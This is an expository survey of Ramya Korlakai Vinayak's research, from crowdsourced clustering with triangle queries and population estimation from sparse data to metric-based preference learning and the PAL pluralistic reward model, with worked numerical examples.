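# Ramya Korlakai Vinayak's work on learning diverse human preferences, from crowdsourced labels to the PAL reward model

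## Learning from noisy crowds and sparse data, 2014 to 2020

Ramya Korlakai Vinayak is a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She studies what one can reliably infer from data supplied by people who make mistakes or answer only a few questions each. She earned a degree in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2011 and a doctorate under Babak Hassibi at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2017, then was a postdoctoral researcher with Sham Kakade at the University of Washington. She joined Wisconsin in August 2020, according to the university's *Focus on new faculty*. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation gave her a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty. She is now Dugald C. Jackson Assistant Professor of electrical and computer engineering, according to the university's *Ramya Korlakai Vinayak*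 page.

### Pairwise comparisons and reward models

Her best-known later work concerns pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two items they prefer. AI developers collect many such comparisons by asking annotators to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs by how much people will probably like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

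The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which statisticians and psychologists worked out in the 1950s. Each item has one score, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

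The BTL model can represent noisy choices but not lasting disagreement between people. Suppose half of a population always prefers the shorter of two replies and the other half always prefers the longer. The choices split evenly, so the best-fitting score gap is 0, as it would be if everyone chose by tossing a coin. For this reason, PAL, the framework that Vinayak's group introduced in 2024, replaces the single score with personal rewards. Her earlier papers, mostly about sorting pictures and estimating probabilities, dealt with the same difficulties of error-prone answers and too few answers from any one person.

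### Asking whether pictures match

Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let researchers pay many people small sums for small tasks, such as labelling images. Most workers can tell a cat from a dog, but few can name a breed such as the Bouvier des Flandres. Korlakai Vinayak's doctoral thesis, *Graph Clustering* (2018), starts from the observation that a worker who cannot name a breed can often still judge whether two dogs belong to the same one. In crowdsourced clustering, an algorithm can sort the images into groups if workers make enough of these judgements, and an expert then needs to name each group only once.

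In the basic task, a worker sees two pictures and says whether they match. Vinayak and Hassibi call this an edge query, because each yes adds a line, or edge, between two items in a graph. It differs from a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two items the worker prefers. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, far too many to pay for, so the researcher asks about a random sample and has to work with a graph that is incomplete and partly wrong.

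In *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016), Vinayak and Hassibi asked whether a different question would yield better data for the same money. A triangle query shows a worker three pictures and asks which of them belong together. It has five possible answers: all three match, none do, or exactly one of the three pairs does. A worker asked about each pair separately could give eight patterns of yes and no, three of which are contradictory, such as saying that 1 matches 2 and 2 matches 3 but 1 doesn't match 3. The triangle query doesn't offer these contradictory answers.

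A simple error model illustrates the possible gain from triangle queries. It assumes that a worker answers any query wrongly with probability ζ, and that the wrong answers to a triangle query are equally likely. In an edge query, the worker therefore misjudges the pair with probability ζ. In a triangle query, one of the four wrong answers still classifies a given matching pair correctly, so the error rate for such pairs falls to 3ζ/4. Two of the four still classify a given non-matching pair correctly, so the error rate for those pairs falls to ζ/2. With ζ at 20%, the rates are 15% and 10%. The model also assumes that people err no more often with three pictures than with two, which has to be tested by experiment.

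Vinayak and Hassibi ran their experiments on Mechanical Turk with two sets of images. Dogs3 held 473 pictures of Norfolk terriers, toy poodles and Bouviers des Flandres. Birds5 held 342 pictures, covering five species plus 50 birds of other species as outliers. Each worker answered either 30 edge queries or 20 triangle queries and received no training or examples. Workers took an average of 8.4 seconds on an edge query and 11.7 on a triangle query for dogs, and 8.3 and 12.1 seconds for birds. Vinayak and Hassibi weighted queries by response time, so a triangle query counted as roughly 1.4 to 1.5 edge queries while covering three pairs.

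The last column of the results table is the variation of information between the true grouping and the one found by clustering with the convex program described below. A perfect match would be 0.

| Images | Query | Workers | Distinct pairs seen | Wrong answers on pairs | Distance from true grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs3 | Edge | 300 | 8,630 | 25.2% | 0.52 |
| Dogs3 | Triangle, same number of pairs | 150 | 8,644 | 19.7% | 0.46 |
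| Dogs3 | Triangle, similar working time | 320 | 17,626 | 20.0% | 0.23 |
| Birds5 | Edge | 300 | 8,319 | 14.8% | 1.04 |
| Birds5 | Triangle, same number of pairs | 155 | 8,600 | 11.0% | 0.91 |
| Birds5 | Triangle, similar working time | 285 | 14,773 | 11.4% | 0.91 |

For dogs, triangles roughly doubled the number of pairs seen for the same working time and cut the error rate by about five percentage points. Triangles also beat edges for birds, but the convex program stayed at 0.91 and found four groups even with nearly twice as many pairs. The likely cause is confusion between the least tern and the Arctic tern. Workers called a picture of one and a picture of the other the same species about 66% of the time in edge queries and 63% in triangle queries, so collecting more answers would only reinforce the mistake.

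A conference reviewer of *Crowdsourced Clustering* was unconvinced by the accounting and asked what would happen if triangles cost much more. If a worker's time grows with the number of pictures, a triangle takes 1.5 times as long as an edge. If it grows with the number of pairs, a triangle takes three times as long and no longer yields more comparisons in the same time. The measured times are near the low end of this range, but they come from photographs that a person can take in at a glance. Another reviewer wondered whether the advantage depended on the clustering algorithm, but two standard methods, k-means and spectral clustering, also did better with triangles on both sets of images.

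### When the clusters can be recovered exactly

The theory behind these experiments comes from work Vinayak published with Samet Oymak and Hassibi in 2014. The answers form an n-by-n table, with a 1 wherever two items match. If every answer were present and correct, the table would consist of solid blocks of ones, one per cluster, and its rank (the number of independent rows) would equal the number of clusters. The real table also has errors and gaps, so the algorithm splits it into a low-rank part and a sparse part that contains the discrepancies. Minimising rank directly is intractable, so the algorithm instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably.

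Let r be the fraction of pairs observed, p the chance that workers join a pair that matches, and q the chance that they join a pair that does not. Vinayak, Oymak and Hassibi proved that the program recovers every cluster exactly, with high probability, when

(size of the smallest cluster) × r × (p − q)

exceeds a noise term that grows in proportion to √n. With r, p and q held fixed, the smallest cluster must therefore contain some multiple of √n items: for 10,000 images, some multiple of 100. Earlier analyses had needed an extra factor of (log n)⁴.

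That proof required the entries of the table to be independent, but the three edges of a triangle come from a single answer. Vinayak and Hassibi therefore divided the table at random into three parts, with one edge from each triangle in each part. The entries within each part are independent, so the old argument applies. Dividing the table makes a noise term about 1.7 times as large when few pairs have been seen, and the extra, cleaner data have to make up for this increase.

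With the average rates measured in the dog experiment, the left-hand side of the theorem's condition is roughly half of what the theorem requires, for both edges and triangles. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the program could still do well, and it did. The evidence that triangles are the better choice comes from the simulations and the Mechanical Turk experiments. The theorem shows that dependence between the edges does not ruin the method.

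The √n barrier applies to random questioning more generally. AIhub's *Crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (2024) relates it to the hidden clique conjecture, the belief that no fast algorithm can find a tightly connected group much smaller than √n hidden in a random graph. Choosing each question based on earlier answers can avoid this barrier. An active algorithm in Korlakai Vinayak's thesis does this, repeating questions and tracking confidence intervals that narrow as answers come in. It finds clusters of any size. The number of queries it needs grows roughly as nK/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of clusters and Δ measures how far the workers are from guessing, so halving Δ quadruples the number of queries. The guarantee also requires q to be below one half, so it would not hold for the two terns either.

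In *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi (2023) tested an active querying algorithm on a real crowdsourcing platform. They concluded that it helps most clearly when clusters are small, and that random querying is often more efficient in practice when they are large.

A reviewer had asked in 2016 why queries should stop at three pictures. Yi Chen and Vinayak took up the question in *Query Design for Crowdsourced Clustering*, first in a workshop version and then in a full paper at the Web Conference (Chen and Vinayak, 2025). They found diminishing returns beyond four or five items per query. They also found that whether workers group two items depends both on how alike the items are and on what else is on the screen, an effect they call contextual bias. For example, workers might group two brown terriers as one breed when they appear beside a white poodle,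 but separate them into two breeds when they appear beside a third terrier.

This conflicts with the 2016 models, in which a worker judges each pair independently and the third picture matters only because it rules out contradictory answers. If the other pictures shift the judgement, a pair has no single error rate to estimate and correct for, and asking more people the same question with the same pictures will not average the error away. The measured advantage of triangles on dogs and birds still holds, but explaining it, or predicting how larger queries would perform, requires a better account of how people respond to a whole screen.

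### Recovering a population from a few answers each

At the University of Washington, Vinayak moved from studying noisy answers to studying scarce ones. For example, a health department might want to know how flu risk is distributed across a population when it knows only how many times each of a million people caught the flu in the last five years, counting at most once a year. Five years is too short to determine any one person's risk. The overall average is easy to compute, but it could be the same whether everyone runs a moderate risk or a few people fall ill every winter.

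Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) stated the problem in general form in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. Each person i in a group of N has an unknown probability p(i) of a yes, drawn from an unknown distribution P*, and the researcher sees t independent yes-or-no outcomes per person. The aim is to recover P* without recovering each p(i). The psychometrician Frederic Lord studied the same question in the 1960s, for test-takers answering a short list of exam questions.

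The naive method estimates each person's probability of answering yes as their share of yes answers. The case t = 2 shows why this fails. Suppose everyone's true probability is exactly 1/2. A quarter of the people will then answer yes twice, half once and a quarter never, so the method will put a quarter of the population at 1, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0. The population will look divided, but the differences are entirely due to chance. Adding people does not help, because even a million will split in the same proportions.

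Pooling the answers before estimating anything removes the illusion. The overall share of yeses gives the average of p, here 1/2. The share of people who said yes twice gives the average of p², here 1/4, because a person with probability p says yes twice with probability p × p. The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average, 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so everyone has the same p. If half the population had p = 0 and half had p = 1, the share of double yeses would be 1/2 and the variance 1/4. Two answers per person are therefore enough to tell these populations apart, although they give almost no information about any individual.

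Two answers per person determine only the mean and variance of p, so populations that share both look identical no matter how large N is. Each additional answer per person reveals one more moment (the average of p³, then of p⁴, and so on), which gives a more detailed picture of how p is distributed.

Vinayak and her co-authors measured error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must be moved to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. In the example with everyone at 1/2, the naive estimate has an error of 0.25, because half of the probability is 0.5 away from its true position. They estimated the distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the one on the interval from 0 to 1 that makes the observed counts most probable. The problem is convex and has no settings to tune. The method also works when the calculation above gives an impossible variance. If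 chance produced 24% with two yeses, 52% with one and 24% with none, that calculation would give a variance of −0.01, while maximum likelihood would return the nearest possible answer, everyone at 1/2.

The error rates, leaving out constant factors, are these:

| Observations per person | Maximum likelihood | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| t up to about log N | 1/t | 1/√t + 1/√N |
| t from about log N to just under N^(2/9) | 1/√(t log N) | 1/√t + 1/√N |

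With a million people and ten observations each, that is 0.1 against roughly 0.32. In both ranges, Vinayak and colleagues matched the maximum likelihood rate with a lower bound, partly from earlier work, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Matching the moments directly works as well in the first range but fails in the second, where its estimates of the higher moments are too noisy.

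Both rates follow from approximating functions with polynomials. With t answers per person, one can estimate the population average of any polynomial in p of degree up to t. Earth mover's distance compares two distributions by their averages over every function that changes no faster than p itself does. A polynomial of degree t can approximate any such function to within about 1/t, which gives the first rate. But the approximating polynomials have coefficients as large as 2^t, which multiply the sampling noise. Once t passes log N, this noise outweighs the approximation error, and the proof has to use polynomials of a lower degree, about √(t log N).

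For a million people, log N is about 14 and N^(2/9) is about 22, so the proven second range is narrow. Vinayak and her co-authors conjectured that it extends to nearly N^(2/3), or 10,000 observations per person. When t is far larger than N, the method is unnecessary because each person's own record is good enough.

Sparse data can also distort estimates of how an event changes people's social contacts, as Cadamuro, Vinayak and colleagues showed in *The Illusion of Change* (2019). If the event changes how much data each person generates, the standard estimates shift even where behaviour does not. In a large set of phone records from Afghanistan, the usual methods substantially overestimated the effect of a violent event on the diversity of people's contacts, and correcting for sparsity gave a much smaller estimate. Vinayak's group later applied the idea of estimating the population without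 estimating each individual to distributions of preferences.

### Automatic labelling

At Wisconsin her group returned to the cost of labels. In threshold-based auto-labelling, people label a small set of examples, and a model trained on some of them labels the rest, but only where its confidence exceeds a threshold. A separate human-labelled validation set determines the threshold. In *Good Data from Bad Models*, Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved bounds on how large the validation set must be. They found that a seemingly bad model can still label a good part of the data accurately, but that confirming this can require a prohibitive amount of human checking. As a rough illustration, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a batch of machine labels are wrong, one has to check about 300 at random and find no mistakes. In a 2024 follow-up, *Pearls from Pebbles*, with Harit Vishwakarma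 again as first author, the group worked on the confidence scores themselves.

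## Learning preferences and similarity together, 2022 to 2024

Adding sugar improves coffee up to a certain amount and then makes it worse, and that amount varies between drinkers. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model that fits this pattern. Each item has a position in a space whose dimensions are its features, such as sweetness and strength. Each person has an ideal point in the same space, the position of the item they would like best, and they prefer whichever of two items is closer to it. Two people can therefore rank the same items in opposite orders without either being mistaken. The BTL model doesn't allow this because it uses a single list of scores. An ideal point also predicts choices between items that nobody has compared, if their features are known.

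Which item is nearer to a person's ideal point depends on how one measures distance. Suppose one cup is 1 unit too sweet for a drinker and another is 1.5 units too strong. By straight-line distance, the sweet cup is nearer. If a unit of sweetness counts double, the sweet cup's distance becomes 2 and the drinker prefers the strong cup. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, observed that nearly all earlier work had assumed straight-line distance. They set out to learn one person's ideal point and distance rule at the same time.

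### From distances to linear equations

The distance rule in this work is the Mahalanobis metric. If items have d features, it consists of a symmetric d-by-d table of numbers, M, and the squared distance between an item x and an ideal point a is

(x − a)ᵀM(x − a)

The diagonal entries of M weight the individual features, and the other entries capture interactions between pairs of features. In the coffee example, the diagonal holds 4 for sweetness and 1 for strength, with zeros elsewhere. M must be positive semidefinite, so no squared distance can be negative.

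Both M and a are unknown, and the formula multiplies them together, which makes the fitting problem hard. Xu and Davenport alternated between the two, holding one fixed while estimating the other. This did well in experiments but came without a guarantee. A change of variables removes the difficulty. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

xᵀMx − 2aᵀMx + aᵀMa

The squared distance to a second item y has the same last term, so that term cancels when one subtracts:

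difference = xᵀMx − yᵀMy + vᵀ(x − y), where v = −2Ma

Because the researcher knows x and y, the difference is a weighted sum of the unknown entries of M and v, with known weights. If a person could report the difference as an exact number, each comparison would give one linear equation, and enough equations would determine M and v. The researcher could then calculate the ideal point from v, as long as every direction in the feature space matters at least a little.

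### Sharing the cost of the metric

In *One for All* (2022), Canal, Mason, Vinayak and Robert Nowak extended the problem to many users. They assumed that users have different ideal points but share one metric, so users agree on which items are alike but not on which are good. Sharing the metric reduces the number of unknowns, which is the minimum number of exact measurements needed. The symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each user's ideal point adds d more. With d = 10, that is 55 for the metric and 10 per user.

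| Users | Measurements per user | Measurements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 21 | 105 |
| 11 | 15 | 165 |
| 55 | 11 | 605 |

Learning a separate metric for each of 55 users would take 3,575 measurements in total, compared with 605 if they shared one. Each user must still supply at least 10 measurements, however many people share the metric, because other users' answers don't help locate that user's ideal point.

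Canal and colleagues proved that these minimum numbers are achievable with a suitable choice of pairs. Badly chosen pairs can repeat information, so the same number of them may not be enough. There must also be at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 different items, or 66 when d = 10. This requirement grows with the square of d, and Canal and colleagues acknowledged that it could be hard to meet when items have many features.

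Real people say which item they prefer, not by how much, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Canal and colleagues therefore looked for the M and the vectors v that best predict the recorded choices. Thanks to the change of variables, this is a convex problem. With K users and N answers in total, they showed that the prediction loss on random pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most about

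√((d² + Kd) / N)

leaving out constants and logarithms. To hold this excess at a fixed level, each user has to answer about d + d²/K questions. Once there are about d users, the second term is no larger than the first, and about d comparisons each are enough. Halving the excess takes four times as many answers.

Each user can answer even fewer comparisons if people attend to only a few directions in the feature space. M then has low rank r, and every v is a combination of the same r directions. Canal and colleagues therefore placed M and all the vectors v side by side in one matrix and limited its nuclear norm, which Vinayak had earlier minimised to find clusters. For normally distributed items and ideal points, they proved that about r comparisons per user suffice when there are about d² users. With 100 features and 5 directions that matter, each person needs to answer on the order of 5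 comparisons instead of 100, but the proof requires on the order of 10,000 users. They believe that about d users would be enough and that the larger number results only from their method of proof.

In a simulation with 10 users, 100 items, 10 features and a metric of rank 1, this method predicted new choices best. Limiting the rank of M alone did less well, and fitting a separate metric to each user did worst.

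Good predictions don't guarantee that the learned metric is the true one. To get that guarantee, Canal and colleagues also assumed that the probability of a choice follows a known curve, such as the one in the BTL model, with the gap in squared distances in place of the gap in scores. Under this assumption, the errors in M and v shrink as the number of answers grows. How fast they shrink when items have many features is still an open question.

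### A test on colours

For a test on real people, Canal and colleagues used data from earlier psychological research in which 48 people had compared 37 colours. Each person had judged every pair in both orders, giving 1,332 answers per person. They trained on up to 300 of each person's answers, tested on the other 1,032, and repeated this over 30 random splits. They described each colour by its coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. The three coordinates are the colour's lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow.

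A learned shared metric predicted choices markedly better than ordinary distance in this space. Canal and colleagues found that the shared metric also did slightly better than a separate metric for each person when each person had answered fewer than about 20 questions, but separate metrics did better after many answers. With only three features, a person's own metric and ideal point have 9 unknowns, which 300 answers are easily enough to estimate. The reversal also suggests that the 48 people weighed the features slightly differently. Accuracy was modest throughout, at roughly 52% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

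Lightness dominated the learned metric, consistent with the psychologists' findings. Canal and colleagues concluded that people's perception of colour is uniform in CIELAB but their preferences are not. It is therefore safer to read M as describing how liking falls off with distance than as describing which colours look alike to people. If CIELAB already matches perception, a metric of perceived similarity should have come out close to ordinary distance.

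### When each person answers too few questions

A neural network may represent a picture with several hundred numbers, but few people will answer several hundred questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, asked whether the metric could still be learned if enough people each answered a few. A few answers are not enough to find anyone's ideal point, but everyone shares the same metric, so it seemed possible to learn it by combining their answers.

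Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, if each user makes d or fewer comparisons, the answers provide no information about the metric, because every possible metric fits them equally well. This holds even with infinitely many users who report exact differences.

The case of a single feature, where M is just one number m, shows why. Suppose someone compares items at positions 0 and 2 and reports a difference in squared distance of −2. This fits m = 1 with an ideal point at 0.5, because 0.25 − 2.25 = −2. It also fits m = 2 with an ideal point at 0.75, because 2 × (0.5625 − 1.5625) = −2. If the same person also compared the items at 0 and 4, the difference would be −12 in the first case and −20 in the second, so the answer would show which m is correct. Adding more people who each answer one question would not, however many there were, because each person has a different unknown ideal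 point, and some ideal point fits their answer under either m.

The argument is the same with d features. For any wrong metric, each of a user's comparisons gives one linear equation for the d unknown entries of that user's v, and d or fewer equations in independent directions always have a solution. If the comparisons form a loop, such as x with y, y with z and x with z, the last difference is the sum of the other two and adds no new constraint. The proof requires the items to be in general position, which excludes special alignments, but items placed at random satisfy this with probability 1.

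Special alignments among the items can also reduce the number of comparisons needed from each user. Suppose that many of the items lie on a flat surface with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. A user's ideal point may lie off the surface, but Wang and colleagues showed that a "phantom" ideal point on the surface gives the same comparisons between those items. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the true ideal point to any item on the surface is the squared distance from the phantom plus a constant, which cancels when two items are compared. The problem for these items therefore has only r dimensions. With exact measurements and a rich enough set of items, r + 1 comparisons from each of r(r + 1)/2 users can determine the metric on the surface.

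The algorithm does this for many surfaces and then combines the results. Suppose coffees vary only in sweetness along one line, only in strength along a second, and equally in both along a third. The first line gives the weight of sweetness, and the second gives the weight of strength. On the third line, squared distance depends on both weights and on the interaction between sweetness and strength, so subtracting the known weights leaves the interaction. Three lines determine the three unknowns of a two-feature metric. A ten-feature metric needs at least 55 lines.

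Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten features, 80 lines and noisy yes-or-no choices. The method recovered the metric well even with two comparisons per user, but it still needed many answers in total. In one experiment, 60 users answered four questions for each line, or 19,200 answers for 80 lines. Recovery remained good when the items lay slightly off their lines but could break down when they lay further away.

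The method has to know which items belong to which surface. Wang and colleagues left finding these groups to future work, along with testing on real items and people. They suggested that developers of large AI models have a reason to favour representations with this structure, because it could reduce the resources needed to fit the models to human preferences. PAL puts the structure in people's preferences instead of in the items, by building each user's preference from a few shared prototypes.

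### Learning the distribution without locating anyone

The group also dealt with scarce answers by estimating how ideal points are spread over the population instead of locating each person's, much as Vinayak had done with probabilities in her flu example. *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements* (Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak, 2022) begins with a simple case in which items and ideal points sit at numbered positions on a line, and each person says how far one item is from their ideal.

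Someone who reports a distance of 3 from an item at position 4 could be at position 1 or 7. Asking different people about different items resolves this ambiguity for the population, though not for each person. With five positions and items at 2 and 3, people who answer "1" about the item at 2 are at position 1 or 3, and people who answer "0" about the item at 3 are at position 3. Subtracting the share who answer "0" about the second item from the share who answer "1" about the first gives the share of the population at position 1. Tatli and colleagues proved that any two items are enough to recover the whole distribution. A single item is enough if it lies at the end of the line, but then an exact answer also reveals the person's position.

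This relies on asking random samples of the same population. If answers contain errors, the researcher must also know how the errors are distributed, and the errors must not obscure the distances too much. In one example with five positions, the condition for recovery holds when answers are off by one in either direction with probability 1/6 each, and fails when the probability is 1/3 each.

People find it easier to choose between two items than to state a distance, so Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) used pairwise comparisons in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, again with one answer per person. They assumed known item features, ordinary distance and error-free answers. A choice between two items shows only which side of the line midway between them a person's ideal lies on, so the researchers aimed to find what share of the population falls in each region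 formed by these lines.

This works with one feature. If three items are at 0, 2 and 6, the midpoints between pairs are 1, 3 and 4. If 30% of people prefer the item at 0 to the one at 2, 50% prefer 0 to 6, and 60% prefer 2 to 6, then 30%, 50% and 60% of ideal points lie below 1, 3 and 4 respectively. The four intervals between and beyond the midpoints therefore contain 30%, 20%, 10% and 40% of the population. Where people lie within each interval remains unknown, though comparing more pairs makes the intervals narrower.

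With two or more features, the distribution of preferences generally cannot be recovered from one answer per person. Suppose half of one sample prefers A to B, and half of another prefers C to D. The people who prefer A may be the same people who prefer C, or they may be the ones who prefer D. Since nobody answered both questions, the data are consistent with either, and asking more people one question each would not help. Tatli and colleagues name the study of polarisation as one use for such distributions, but single answers don't show whether opinions on different questions go together.

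The percentages for each question still limit how many people can hold each combination of preferences. If 90% prefer A to B and 80% prefer C to D, between 70% and 80% must prefer both A and C. Tatli and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for every region. They also found special cases where the shares can be determined exactly. For example, if everybody prefers A to B, the second question alone determines the shares. Knowing that only a few regions contain anyone is not enough by itself to determine them. For other cases, they proposed choosing a distribution in which neighbouring regions have similar density. This gives a single estimate, but the smoothness assumption can introduce error that does not vanish as the number of people grows.

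To test the method on real choices, Tatli and colleagues had 6,000 workers on Mechanical Turk compare five shoes in all ten pairs. The method is meant to avoid such repeated questioning, but they needed some workers' complete answers as a reference distribution to check its estimate. They gave the method only one answer from each of the other workers.

Even a perfectly known distribution does not locate any one person's ideal. In the three-item example, a newcomer's ideal has a 40% chance of lying above 4. If they then prefer the item at 6 to the one at 0, their ideal lies above 3, and the chance rises to 40 out of 50, or 80%. Tatli and colleagues propose using the distribution as a starting point, so that a new user has to answer fewer questions.

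## A reward model built from shared prototypes, 2024 to 2025

Few people answer enough questions to train a reward model of their own, but many people have similar tastes. To use those similarities, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) proposed *PAL*, short for "pluralistic alignment", which learns a few typical preferences, or prototypes, from everybody's pairwise comparisons and describes each user as a blend of them. In a revised version for the machine learning conference ICLR, also called *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved bounds on how many answers each user must give. Daiwei Chen is the first author of both versions and Vinayak is the last.

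### The case against a single reward

The BTL model treats lasting disagreement as noise, so its single ranking is wrong for the minority. Suppose 70 of 100 people always prefer the longer of two summaries and 30 always prefer the shorter. The best-fitting score gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which gives each person a 70% chance of choosing the longer summary. More data makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but the ranking still puts the longer summary first, which is wrong for the same 30 people. A model fitted to each person's taste could predict every choice.

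Chen and colleagues argue that people differ systematically and are not noisy copies of one universal judge, which counts against using a single reward for everyone. They also argue that people with similar backgrounds, such as education or culture, share parts of their preferences. Prototypes are useful because they can capture these shared parts, whereas a fully separate model for each person would need a lot of data from that person and would not help predict anyone else's preferences.

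With three or more options, a single reward can rank another option above the one most people prefer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review a proof that BTL training on pooled comparisons implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position on the voters' lists. Suppose 60 people rank a long summary first, a medium one second and a short one third, while 40 rank them medium, short, long. The medium summary has an average position of 1.6 and the long one 1.8, so the medium summary wins, although 60% of people prefer the long one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the voting rule came with the loss function, and the developers never chose it.

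### Axes chosen by designers

Some developers train separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then adjust the weight of each. Chen and colleagues call this approach top-down because the designer decides which qualities count. If a user mainly wants dry humour but nobody collected ratings of humour, adjusting the weights won't provide it. PAL instead uses the comparisons people make to learn how their preferences differ.

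Chen and colleagues extend this criticism to the methods that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The roadmap describes three kinds of pluralistic model: one that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, one that users can steer towards a given perspective, and one whose answers are as varied as those of a given population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalised reward models in the steerable group, where PAL also belongs.

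The roadmap also proposes three kinds of benchmark, and the criticism applies to only two of them. Multi-objective benchmarks score a model on several objectives, and trade-off steerable benchmarks test whether it can shift between them. Both require someone to choose the objectives. A jury-pluralistic benchmark instead has a separate utility function for each juror and a rule for combining the functions. The designer picks the jury and the rule, but not the qualities that jurors may care about. Sorensen and colleagues say the main limitation of this approach is the amount of data needed to estimate each juror's function. PAL addresses that problem, so it complements this part of the roadmap.

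PAL's designers still choose the number of prototypes, the model that represents the responses and the responses that people compare. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that people cannot select a viewpoint that never appears among the candidates. Similarly, if every summary in the data is solemn, PAL will not learn that some people prefer humorous ones.

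### When people must share one outcome

Personal rewards are enough when each person can receive a different response. But a public website shows everyone the same notice, and a company may want one policy on dangerous requests. If 70 readers want a long notice and 30 want a short one, knowing each reader's preference does not settle which one to publish.

That requires a rule for combining preferences, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a long notice gives 70 people a satisfaction of 10 and the other 30 a satisfaction of 2, while a medium notice gives everyone 7. The long notice has the higher average, 7.6 against 7, but the medium notice is better for the worst-off readers, 7 against 2. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that ranges from maximizing the average to maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off. They also warn that values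 reported by different people may not be on the same scale. Pairwise comparisons make this harder because they show which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Averaging the prototypes instead of the people would not avoid the problem. Wu and Bodhwani note that with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If PAL learned two prototypes that favor long summaries and one that favors short ones, long summaries would get two thirds of the weight regardless of how many people preferred them.

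An and Du likewise conclude that pluralistic methods change whose preferences are combined without solving the problems of combining them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites Arrow's impossibility theorem as a reason to personalise. The theorem shows that no method of combining ranked lists can meet a short set of reasonable conditions. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF. Even if they did, the argument would help only where different people can have different outcomes.

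According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), ordinary training settles the trade-offs between people's values while obscuring how. PAL has the advantage of keeping the rewards separate until somebody picks a rule for combining them, so others can inspect and dispute that choice.

### Ideal points and prompts

PAL uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to turn each prompt and each response into a list of D numbers called an embedding. A learned function f then maps embeddings into a space where distance reflects how similar responses seem to people. In the simplest setups, f is a two-layer neural network and the foundation model stays unchanged. All users share f, as they shared a metric in the work of Canal and colleagues.

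There are two versions. In PAL-A, each user has an ideal point a, which is a blend of K prototype points:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The user weights w are non-negative and add up to one. Chen and colleagues define the reward in PAL-A as the squared distance between the response and the ideal point, so a smaller "reward" means a better response. A footnote in the first version by Chen and colleagues concedes that it is really a cost. To keep one convention, the scores below put a minus sign in front of the squared distance, so higher is always better:

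PAL-A score = −‖f(response, prompt) − f(a)‖²

In a simple example, length is the only feature, f leaves it unchanged, and the two prototypes are at 0 and 10. Two users each choose between summaries at 4 and 9. The first user's weights are (0.3, 0.7), which give an ideal point of 7. The summaries score −9 and −4, so this user should choose the one at 9. The second user's weights are (0.8, 0.2), which give an ideal point of 2 and scores of −4 and −49, so this user should choose the one at 4.

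One can also read the blend as a weighted vote between the prototypes. The prototype at 0 scores the shorter summary 81 − 16 = 65 points higher, and the prototype at 10 scores the longer one 36 − 1 = 35 points higher. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), the longer summary wins by 0.7 × 35 − 0.3 × 65 = 5, the same gap as before. The two calculations give the same gap whenever f is linear.

In PAL-A, a user's ideal point is the same for every prompt. But someone may want a brief reply about a train time and a long one about a diagnosis. PAL-B replaces the prototype points with K functions g that turn the prompt into a preferred direction, and scores a response by how well it lines up with the user's blend of those directions:

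PAL-B score = f(response) · (w₁g₁(prompt) + … + w_K g_K(prompt))

The dot is the inner product, which is larger when two directions are closer. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the score is a weighted average of the scores from K prototype reward models. (The printed formula for PAL-B has the opposite sign, but training can adjust f to compensate.) The weights don't change with the prompt, so if someone agrees with one prototype about recipes and another about politics, PAL-B can represent this only if some blend of the prototypes combines those tastes.

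Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They got PAL-A to perform about as well in most settings, but found that this could take more engineering effort.

### Training the model and placing new users

Training begins with random values for f, the prototypes and each user's weights. The algorithm draws a random batch of comparisons from different users, blends the prototypes for each user and scores both responses in each comparison. It adjusts all the values to reduce a loss that penalises scoring the rejected response above the chosen one. It repeats these steps until the model stops improving.

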